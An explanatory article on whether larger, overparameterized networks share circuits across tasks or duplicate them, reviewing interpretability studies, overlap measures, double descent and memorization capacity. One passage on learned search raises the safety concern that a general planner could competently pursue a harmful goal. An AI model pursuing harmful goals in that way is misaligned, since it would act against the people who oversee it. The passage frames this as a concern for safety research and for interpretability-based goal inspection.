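# How model scale and overparameterization affect the sharing of computation across tasks

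## Shared and separate computation in one network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets them by running the network on examples and adjusting the numbers until the answers come close to the right ones. One network can learn many tasks, some of which overlap. For example, splitting a restaurant bill and solving a physics problem both need addition. The network may learn one mechanism for addition that it uses in every task, or a separate mechanism for each. Researchers disagree about which outcome becomes more common as networks grow.

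Suppose a network must plan road routes, schedule meetings and solve sliding-tile puzzles. Each of these is a task, meaning a family of inputs that call for the same kind of answer. The tasks look different, but each has a starting point, a set of allowed moves and a goal. A driver starts in one town and follows roads to another. A scheduler starts with an empty timetable and adds one meeting at a time until all are placed without clashes. A puzzle solver starts with scrambled tiles and slides one at a time until they are in order. Training could produce one planning circuit that accepts any start, moves and goal, or three circuits that each plan for one task only.

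### Parameters, layers and gradient descent

A network computes in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using its parameters and passes the results on. A layer is made up of units called neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. One run from input to output is a forward pass, which normally uses each layer once.

Most current language models are transformers, a design with two main kinds of component in every layer. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the word "there" can draw on the name of a town several sentences back. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe both kinds of component as reading from and writing to a common channel, the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling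 steps, the content of the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the numerical encoding of the input and the other terms are what each layer's components have added. For the example network, this means that a planning circuit in the middle layers could serve all three tasks, provided that earlier layers write roads, calendars and tiles into the stream in a form the circuit can use.

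Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is averaged over the training data. With θ standing for all the parameters, the loss of the example network is

L(θ) = p_R L_R(θ) + p_M L_M(θ) + p_Z L_Z(θ),

where L_R, L_M and L_Z are the average errors on routes, meetings and puzzles, and each p is that task's share of the data. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

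θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Here ∇L is the gradient (the list of those rates of change) and η is the step size. Training repeats this step many times. The formula contains no term for the number of planning circuits, so any tendency to form one circuit rather than three must come indirectly from the loss, the starting values of the parameters or penalties that engineers add.

### Routines and circuits

A routine is a computation the network has learned, described by what it does, such as finding a sequence of moves that reaches the goal. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that carries out the routine. Barez and colleagues formally define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's graph of computations. The subgraph's nodes are components or units of representation, and its edges are the paths information takes between them.

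Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mapped a complete circuit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code with most parameters forced to zero, so each neuron had few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and found one with 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

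Two tests supported the claim that this circuit performs the task. Freezing everything outside such a circuit at its average activation left performance on the task intact, and deleting the circuit's own nodes greatly reduced it. However, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, presents evidence that circuits extracted in this way do not match what the model computes. A circuit diagram is therefore best read as a hypothesis about the network, and the amount of experimental support varies from one diagram to another.

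The example network can use shared computation, where one circuit does the same job for several tasks, or cross-task duplication, where separate circuits do the same job for different tasks. A circuit that recognises road names and another that recognises tile numbers do different jobs, so having both is not duplication.

Real networks can also share some computation across tasks and keep the rest separate. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks on families of rule-based tasks, with a penalty that pushed them to use fewer connections. Task-specific parts developed mainly in the deeper layers, while earlier layers kept computation that several tasks used. The example network might likewise use shared computation to read all three problems and separate computation to plan for each.

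A network with three good planning circuits and a network with one could produce identical routes, timetables and puzzle solutions, so these answers do not show which arrangement a network has. Mistakes are more informative, though still ambiguous. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to total 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered nine in all three trials. Asked to total 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten in all three. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model added by different means in the two contexts, but a single adding circuit that received a garbled version of the animal question could also explain the answers.

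Whether tasks share a mechanism matters even when all the answers are correct. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one mechanism does arithmetic for calculus and another does it for physics, a better method learned in calculus will not carry over to physics. In the example, a network with three planning circuits could learn to back out of dead ends from road closures and still get stuck on puzzles.

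### The spare-capacity argument

One line of reasoning predicts that duplication will persist in large models:

1. Separate circuits cost parameters.
2. Training merges separate circuits only when parameters are scarce.
3. Large models have parameters to spare.
4. So in large models separate circuits persist.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that a planning circuit takes 10 million parameters and that three tasks, involving roads, calendars and tiles, each need planning. A shared circuit also needs 1 million parameters per task to translate the task into a common format and translate the resulting plan back. Sharing then takes 13 million parameters, while three separate circuits take 30 million. If only 20 million parameters are available for planning, three full circuits do not fit, so keeping them separate makes each one worse. If a billion are available, both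 arrangements fit easily. Sharing would still save 17 million parameters, but the saving lowers the loss only if those parameters are useful elsewhere in the network.

The experiments in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) can give "scarce" and "to spare" an experimental meaning. In them, one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher's width (the number of neurons in a layer) determines how hard the task is. While the student is narrower than the teacher, extra parameters gradually improve its performance, a regime the paper calls capacity-limited. Once the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the task is saturated. In these terms, spare capacity is the parameters a model has beyond those it needs to reach its training loss. Under Premise 3, large models are in the saturated regime, at least for the routines in question.

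The argument depends mostly on premise 2, especially the word "only". A sharing pressure is anything in training that makes a shared circuit more likely to be learned or kept. The argument requires scarcity to be the only significant sharing pressure, so that without it nothing pushes three planning circuits to become one. It also requires separate circuits to form first, since a network that learned a single circuit from the start would have nothing to merge.

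Kumar and colleagues describe much the same end state but explain it differently. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to split a single concept, such as how to add numbers, into disconnected pieces that are used in different contexts. They attribute this to gradient descent moving directly towards a fixed objective, which can bypass a basic regularity that would have been useful later. Surplus parameters play no special part in their explanation, so someone could accept it and reject the spare-capacity argument, or the reverse.

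### The shared-payoff argument

The opposing argument starts from the training data:

1. Broader data contain more tasks with common structure.
2. A general routine lowers the loss on all of these tasks, rare ones included.
3. Larger models can represent and learn such routines.
4. So scale increases sharing.

"Scale" here means more parameters together with more and broader data, which is how developers have usually enlarged their models.

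The loss formula shows why sharing a circuit can help a rare task. Suppose that puzzles make up one example in a thousand. If puzzles have their own planning circuit, only the gradient term p_Z∇L_Z improves it, with p_Z = 0.001. A shared circuit receives the sum of all three tasks' gradients, so the many route and meeting examples improve the same parameters that puzzles use. The puzzle data then only have to teach the translation into and out of the common format. This benefit depends on the three gradients pointing in similar directions, because the gradients conflict when a change to the shared circuit helps routes but harms puzzles. *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, by Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, makes such agreement central to its account of language models. It proposes that gradients common to many examples lead to common solutions, which then generalize.

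Pope (2022) proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Hypothesis*, a forum post on why gradient descent might prefer general circuits. Pope imagined a network that has to memorize two input–output pairs. It could use two attention heads, each of which recognises one input and produces one output, or a single head that handles both. Training strengthens each specialised head only when its own input comes up, and updates for all other examples tend to weaken it. The combined head is strengthened twice as often, so Pope expected it to eventually prevail, even though specialised circuits are easier to form at first. In this argument, a circuit is more general if it gets more training examples right, so a general circuit could still fail on every new input. Pope presented the idea as probably true but had not tested it.

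Premise 3 resembles a claim by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that fewer representations of data work for many tasks than for a few, and that bigger models are more likely to find a good one and more strongly biased towards simple solutions. Their paper is about whether different models represent the same data alike, not whether one model shares computation across tasks. Two networks could represent nearly the same towns as close together even if one had a single planning circuit and the other had three, so the paper's reasoning supports the shared-payoff argument more than its evidence does.

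Both arguments start from the premise that larger models have more room, but they differ on whether anything besides a shortage of room pushes training towards shared circuits. They also involve different experiments. The spare-capacity argument is easiest to picture with the tasks held fixed, so that a network a hundred times larger learns the same routes, meetings and puzzles. In the shared-payoff argument, the data grow as well, so the larger network also learns from delivery rounds, school timetables and chess problems. A result from one experiment need not hold in the other.

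### Learned search, unified and narrow

The planning circuit in the example performs a kind of search. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) defined general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range, which need not include every possible problem, and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal.

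The definition does not require the process to list complete plans and test each one. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a standard path-finding algorithm solves smaller problems, such as how to reach Sacramento or Portland, and uses a rule of thumb to choose which ones to work on. One way to produce such rules is to drop some of the constraints. If a driver could ignore the road layout, the best route would be a straight line, so straight-line distance helps the algorithm choose which towns to try next. Similarly, a meeting scheduler can look for times when everyone is free before considering rooms, and a sliding-tile solver can count the moves each tile would need if tiles could pass through each other. A single planning circuit could contain this general method and take the details of the roads, calendars or tiles as inputs.

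In a reply to johnswentworth, Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition of "search" may be too broad. It seems to include direct calculations, such as the matrix formula that fits a line to data in one step. He would reserve the word for processes that propose and evaluate candidates. This matters in practice because a researcher looking for candidates inside a network could miss a planner that works in some other way.

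Learned search is search that a network acquires through training rather than from a programmer. It is unified if the network uses one search process across many kinds of problem, and narrow if the process is tied to one kind. In the example, a single planner for routes, meetings and puzzles is unified search, while a separate planner for each is narrow search. *Searching for Search*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, notes that unified search must take its target as an input, because a process with one target built into it cannot serve others. A narrow route planner can have "shortest driving time" built into its parameters. Language models may also plan in a patchier way, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes as "piecemeal planning abilities" rather than a unified mechanism. Or a network may do little search, relying instead on a large collection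 of rules of thumb that map situations directly to answers.

Safety researchers care about the difference because a unified search process could be pointed at any goal within its range. If interpretability tools could find the process and the place where it receives its target, developers might be able to read or replace the goal, a strategy that johnswentworth lists among the implications of general-purpose search. This flexibility is also dangerous because a planner that accepts any goal will pursue a harmful one just as competently, and johnswentworth warns that a system's abilities could jump once it acquires such a planner. With many narrow searches, the goal is not stored in a single place, so changing the route planner's target would not change the meeting planner, and developers would have to inspect and correct the circuits piece by piece. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow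 circuits*, a 2026 forum post that describes language models as vast collections of simple circuits, treats this as fairly good news because ordinary safety training could strengthen, weaken or delete the circuits individually, limited mainly by the amount of computation spent.

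## Kinds of duplication in trained networks and how they are measured

A trained network can repeat a computation in several ways, and not all of them affect whether tasks share circuits. Suppose the planning circuit in the example network has a neuron whose activation tracks the current state's distance from the goal. Training might produce thirty such neurons, each with slightly different random errors, so that later layers can average them. These neurons are clones, near-identical units that do the same job for the same tasks. If planning routes and planning meetings both use all thirty, the two tasks still share all their planning.

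With cross-task duplication, the network would instead have one planner for routes and another for meetings. Damage to the route planner would not affect meeting scheduling, whereas damage to all thirty clones would impair both tasks.

A backup circuit also repeats a job, but it contributes little until the main circuit fails. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin et al., 2026) describes an example from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Certain attention heads normally copy a name into the answer. When researchers disabled those heads, others that had been largely inactive took over. Such a backup could support a planner used only for routes or one used for both tasks, so finding a backup would not show whether the two tasks share a planner.

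Confusing these forms of repetition can lead to wrong conclusions about what tasks share. A researcher who counts near-identical neurons might report duplication between tasks that share all their computation. Another might delete a planner that both tasks use, see no change in either task because a backup takes over, and conclude that neither task used it.

### Clones in wide networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found clones in image classifiers. They trained networks of increasing width. In the widest, which had 512 or 1,024 neurons in the last layer before the output, they kept a random subset of that layer's neurons, silenced the rest and measured accuracy without retraining. Subsets above a critical size did about as well as complete networks whose last layer had as many neurons as the subset. The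 critical size was about 50 neurons for telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, 100 for sorting pictures into ten classes and 200 for a hundred classes.

Beyond that point, the error on new images approximately followed

error(w) = error_∞ + c/√w,

where w is the number of neurons kept, c is a constant and error_∞ is the error of 20 of the widest networks averaged together. Averaging w independent measurements of the same quantity reduces random error at the same rate. Doimo and colleagues therefore concluded that the additional neurons repeat features the layer already has, with independent noise. They could also reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly from a large enough subset, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. They call such a subset a clone, so the near-identical units in their networks are groups of neurons rather than single ones.

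Clones appeared only when training included weight decay and continued until the network made no errors on its training data. Weight decay penalizes the squared size of the parameters, and this penalty need not be higher for several weak copies than for one strong neuron. Networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures, did not reach zero training errors. The widest, with 8,192 neurons in its last layer, still misclassified about 8% of its training images and had no clones.

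Each of these networks learned a single classification task, so the experiments could not reveal duplication across tasks. They do show that extra width can produce copies that serve the same task and improve accuracy on it, a use for surplus neurons that the spare-capacity argument does not include.

### Learning to add twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) ran an early test for cross-task duplication. They trained small networks to add two pairs of numbers and output the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own input and output neurons, but a single adding circuit could have served both.

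Csordás and colleagues looked for the weights behind each sum by freezing the trained network and learning a mask, which keeps or removes each weight. They trained the mask on one sum, with a penalty for every weight kept, and this left a small subnetwork that could still compute that sum. They then inverted the mask to remove exactly the weights that the first sum needed. In a feedforward network, which passes information through its layers once, accuracy on the first sum fell to 20% while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. They also tested an LSTM, which applies the same weights at every time step and so could have processed the pairs in turn. Its accuracy fell to 2% on the first sum and stayed at 100% on the second.

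The networks appear to have learned addition twice, although a network with two identical adders, both used for both sums, could in principle produce the same result. The mask for the first sum might keep one adder and discard the other as unnecessary. Inverting the mask would then leave the second sum with a working adder, but the first sum would fail because its input connections would be gone.

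In another experiment, the networks learned addition and multiplication through the same input and output neurons. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between them. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on where information entered and left the network than on whether the operations were similar.

They suggested that networks duplicate circuits because routing inputs to a shared circuit in a common format is hard to learn, and not simply because the networks have spare parameters. A shared adder must receive numbers from different places in the same format, but in an ordinary network the weights that move information also transform it. Training rarely produced weights that delivered both pairs of numbers in the same format. Similarly, in the planning example, the network would have to translate roads and calendars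 into a format that one planner can use.

A third experiment more directly supports the spare-capacity argument. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels differently. A new first layer could have undone each scrambling and passed the result to the existing later layers. But the network used mostly new weights while it had free ones, and shared weights only once a layer was full. When the researchers initialized the masks to favour old weights, the later layers shared much more, so a shared solution was available.

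Unlike in ordinary training, however, the network learned the tasks one at a time and could not change weights reserved for earlier tasks. A language model trains on many tasks at once, and each can change a circuit that another uses. The experiment shows that a network with free space may not reuse an existing circuit, but it does not show that tasks learned together would form separate circuits.

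### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if training has split one concept into separate pieces, as they believe happened with addition in GPT-3. They call it entangled if functions that should be independent affect one another, as when the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the foliage behind the person.

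Kumar and colleagues' main evidence that conventional training produces such representations comes from two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so any neuron's activation across all positions can also be displayed as a picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing ones they liked, while an algorithm mutated and gradually enlarged the networks that drew them. The researchers gave the second network the same structure but random initial weights, then trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

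The two networks produced effectively identical pictures, but their neurons behaved differently. Left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers of the Picbreeder network and persisted to the output, whereas in the trained network it appeared only at the output layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could widen the mouth or close an eye, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the skull irregularly. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the trained network computes the two sides separately. The left and right halves are therefore something like two tasks that each use their own copy of the same routine.

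One objection is that the trained network might contain orderly features spread across many neurons, which would look disordered if each neuron were examined alone. Kumar and colleagues looked for such features with a statistical method that recombines neurons, and also changed many weights together in random directions. The contrast between the networks remained. This makes it less likely that the contrast came from looking at the wrong units, but it does not show that there are two complete circuits doing the same job. An irregular distortion shows that a weight affects the two sides differently, which could also happen if the two sides shared part of their computation.

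The comparison also leaves the cause uncertain. The Picbreeder network grew from a smaller one, developed symmetry long before it resembled a skull, and never had the skull as a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues think the lack of a target may matter most. They cite an earlier study in which the same breeding algorithm, given Picbreeder images as targets, produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. Training on a single image also does little to favor representing symmetry only once, because a network that draws both halves correctly has no other skulls to learn.

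Larger models make the hypothesis harder to test from behaviour. GPT-4 correctly added up every kind of object in the questions that had confused GPT-3. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the model may have unified its ways of adding or may have acquired enough separate ones to cover the common cases. They propose training networks on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether the networks come to represent symmetry as a single internal feature or develop more fractures as the loss falls. They expect fractures to persist where examples are scarce, including at the frontiers of research, even if more data unifies common concepts.

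### Comparing circuits by their parts

In language models, researchers usually look for sharing by comparing circuits. They score each part of the network by how much the answer changes when they replace its activation, often with one from a slightly altered input. The highest-scoring parts form the task's circuit. A common measure of the overlap between two circuits A and B is the Jaccard index,

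J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no parts in common.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were together and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and must complete the sentence with "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads found in either circuit, 25 were in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Both circuits detect a repeated word, use it to select among candidates and copy the selected word into the answer. They differ mainly in how they select, since inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated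 name in the name task, while a different group of heads points them towards the right object in the colour task.

High overlap could come from a common algorithm or from parts that every task needs. To tell these apart, Li and Subramani (2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) compared six largely unrelated tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and multiple-choice science questions. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and used two automated scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples. They then deleted each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

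They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. The results were nearly opposite:

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Extra accuracy lost when deleting a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points (EAP-IG), 5.4 points (RelP) | 29.4 points (EAP-IG), 26.8 points (RelP) |
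| Jaccard index between the two methods' circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

When circuits were made of whole components, deleting another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as deleting the task's own. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random tenths of a model. Yet the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task reached only 0.23. The choice of method could therefore affect a circuit more than the choice of task.

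Much of the overlap came from MLP blocks. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. A block contains thousands of neurons, so circuits for route planning and meeting planning could use separate neurons in the same blocks and still appear to overlap completely. Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies, including Merullo and colleagues', did not establish whether the shared parts reflect a common algorithm or are simply necessary for every task. This criticism applies less to Merullo and colleagues' 78% figure, which counts only attention heads, than to a count that includes MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues also note that a published circuit for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in the smallest GPT-2.

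Circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. This low overlap is weaker evidence of widespread duplication because the neurons also varied greatly between examples of a single task. Neurons specific to one task may also do a job that the other does not need, such as recognising numerals or names. Duplication requires separate neurons to do the same job, and a list of neurons does not show what each one does.

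### Several valid circuits for one task

Circuits can differ even when the task stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave models a sequence of words in which the opening words later reappear. The model had to supply the word that followed them the first time. The rule never changed, but the researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a mixed control set. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and compared the circuits by their edges, the connections between components.

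In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, while repeated extractions from the same band reached 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different means. Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges found in only one band's circuit to the edges shared by all the circuits. This improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the model used different computations for different bands.

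The same procedure detected a real difference in small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Deleting components directly showed that the two rules relied on different ones in six of these models, and the circuit comparison found differences in both structure and function. Its failure to find such differences in Pythia is therefore informative, at least for connections between whole components.

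Overlap between repeated extractions from the same band fell from 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.39 in the largest. A researcher who compared model sizes by overlap alone could mistake this drop for growing duplication, even though the task and its input band were the same.

After finding one circuit for the name task in GPT-2, Chen and colleagues searched for a different one by penalizing reuse of the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each chose the correct name over the distractor every time, even with all other connections set to zero. Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are alternative mechanisms already active in normal operation, unlike backups, which become active after damage.

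Their own results give reason to doubt that the two circuits are independent. When they removed the first circuit from GPT-2 and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The second circuit may depend on some of the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the remaining connections may have interfered with it. In either case, a circuit that can perform a task alone does not necessarily work as a backup in the full model.

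### Testing for the same function

Components that tasks share can also do different things in each one. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about which points in a small graph were connected. One instruction asked about the first fact and another about the second. In two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they left the written instruction unchanged but edited an early internal state to switch the task. The models then answered the other question on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. The same attention heads now responded mainly to the other fact, and their outputs affected later parts of the model differently.

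This shows that a list of the heads that tasks have in common does not specify what those heads do, but the result does not rule out a shared routine. The heads may perform the same operation in each task, such as reading whichever fact the task requires, even though that fact differs. A shared planner would likewise respond to roads in one problem and calendars in another. The test is whether its internal steps play the same role in both.

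In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of equivalence between two ways of posing the same task. A prompt could ask for the capital of Japan in words, or give examples of countries with their capitals and end with "Japan". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found attention heads whose outputs describe the task, with words such as "cities". The two styles of prompt shared 73% of these heads on average.

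Yang and colleagues then copied the heads' average activations into a prompt that named the country but not the task. Activations from either prompt style raised accuracy by a similar amount. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks use some of the same heads. The experiment therefore tested what the heads contribute as well as which heads are present. However, it compared different prompts for one task, and the same approach would have to work across tasks to show that they share computation.

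Merullo and colleagues came closer to this in GPT-2. The inhibition heads from the name task were active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. Adjusting four attention heads so that the colour circuit behaved like the name circuit raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the 78% overlap, although GPT-2 was not using the inhibition step effectively in the colour task before the adjustment.

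For the planning example, a convincing test would make the same intervention in both tasks and look for the same functional change. Suppose a researcher finds where the network represents the penalty for a step in a plan. If the tasks share a planner, raising that penalty in the same way should make the route avoid a particular road and the timetable avoid a particular slot. An equally large change elsewhere in the network should not have this effect, and raising the penalty should not affect an unrelated task, such as translation. If the planners are separate, changing the penalties inside the route planner should not change the timetable. The intervention would have to reach every copy of the penalty signal, since unchanged copies could mask the effect. It would also establish sharing only for the stage of computation it changes, because two separate planners could read their penalties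 from one source. The researcher would need to repeat the test on later stages, such as choosing which partial plan to extend.

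## What spare capacity is and whether frontier models have it

The third premise of the spare-capacity argument is that large models have more parameters than they need. Whether they do depends on the training data as well as the parameter count, because a billion parameters may be far more than a network needs for one dataset and far too few for another. It also depends on what the parameters are used for. A language model could have too few parameters to store everything in its training text and still have plenty for a second planning circuit.

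### Overparameterization and double descent

A network is overparameterized if it has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly in many different ways. The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a model can fit the data exactly.

Suppose a model predicts how long it takes to drive along a road. The drive always takes 10 minutes, but a faulty clock records 10 minutes for one training trip and 11 for another. The first trip was dry with no passengers, and the second had 0.1 cm of rain and one passenger. The table shows what happens as the model gains parameters.

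| Parameters | Error on each training trip | Prediction for a new trip with 1 cm of rain and one passenger | Error on the new trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base time | 0.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Base time, rain | none | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Base time, rain, passengers | none | 11.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

With two parameters, the model is at the interpolation threshold. Only one setting fits both trips. It adds 10 minutes per centimetre of rain, so 0.1 cm accounts for the extra minute. With three parameters, infinitely many settings fit. If gradient descent starts from zero, it finds the one whose parameters have the smallest sum of squares. That setting adds 0.99 minutes for the passenger and 0.1 minutes per centimetre of rain.

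In larger experiments, the error on new data often falls as models grow, rises to a peak near the threshold and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. A peak can also appear when the dataset grows and the model stays the same, because fitting more data exactly takes more parameters.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces double descent in simple linear models, so the effect is not peculiar to neural networks. Wilson argues that a very flexible model can work well if it is mildly biased toward simple solutions. For example, a polynomial with 150 powers of x can pass through points on a straight line in countless ways, but training will produce the line if it penalizes higher powers more heavily. Overparameterization therefore makes separate circuits possible, but how likely they are depends on how training is biased among the solutions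 that fit. Evan Hubinger's argument that double descent makes learned search more likely in large models relies on such a bias.

The three-parameter model has spare capacity because two parameters were enough to reach zero training loss. If it had to fit a thousand trips with random clock errors, it could no longer match them all, and each parameter would help lower the loss.

### From storing examples to storing features

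Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, examined what changes inside a network as its training data grow. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used a network small enough to draw on a page. Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, and each feature had a one in a thousand chance of being nonzero. The network had to compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct it:

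h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x is the input, h is the pair of numbers, x′ is the reconstruction, W and b are the parameters, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

When the training set was small, the network gave each training example its own point in the two-dimensional space of h, and these points formed the corners of a regular polygon. This solution memorizes the training examples and works only on them. With a large training set, the network instead represented five of the 10,000 features, arranged as a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. This solution generalizes because the same five features also occur in new inputs. Between these sizes, the arrangement was messy and the error on new inputs had a clear peak, as in double descent. Henighan and colleagues also varied the width of h and found regions where either widening the network or adding data made performance worse.

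Two researchers replicated the main result. Marius Hobbhahn found the same patterns with a tenth as many features. Adam Jermyn found them too, but his networks began to learn general features at about 20,000 examples rather than 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference.

Jermyn also tested why the switch happens and found that it depended on how often each feature appeared. Networks learned general features once each had appeared roughly ten times. Changing the weight decay did not move the switch. If the cause were a lack of room for examples, heavier weight decay should have brought the switch forward, because it keeps the parameters small and so makes it harder to fit in more examples. The pattern was less tidy in networks with a wider h, so this explanation may be incomplete. Still, the results suggest that a network can switch to a general solution because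 the solution's parts recur in the data, without running out of room.

Another of Jermyn's experiments shows that limited capacity does not always favour the general solution. In a set of 30,000 examples, he repeated one example five times. The network stored that example alongside four features and dropped the fifth. When he repeated more than five examples, they displaced all five features. The network used its limited capacity for whatever lowered the loss most, which could be a frequently repeated example rather than a general feature.

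### Parameters and training data in language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) uses about 20 training tokens per parameter, following a well-known recommendation from 2022. Developers often use many more, since a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. The table gives figures for four open models. Three of them use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token.

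| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 1,180 |
| EMO (2026) | 14 billion | 1 billion | 1.05 trillion | 75 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | not published | unknown |

The Qwen3 figures come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), and the figures for EMO, a research model, come from *EMO* (2026). Kimi K3's total parameter count comes from Kimi's announcement. Its active parameter count comes from *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The article also notes that the developer has not disclosed how many tokens it used.

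To compare a model with its data, one also needs to know how much a parameter can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small transformers on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained

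64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits.

As Morris and colleagues added strings, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead measured the storage of facts. They trained models on biographies of invented people, which included each person's birth date, university, employer and so on. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-string method to its own small transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter clearly depends on the set-up, but in all three studies total storage grew roughly in proportion to the number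 of parameters.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B can store

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits,

or about one bit for every 520 tokens of its training data. At 2 bits per parameter, it is one bit for every 940 tokens. Suppose, conservatively, that each token carries one bit of information that no general knowledge of language could predict. Then the model has room for about a five-hundredth of that information at best. It is far from being able to fit its data exactly, so it is not overparameterized in the sense that the driving model was.

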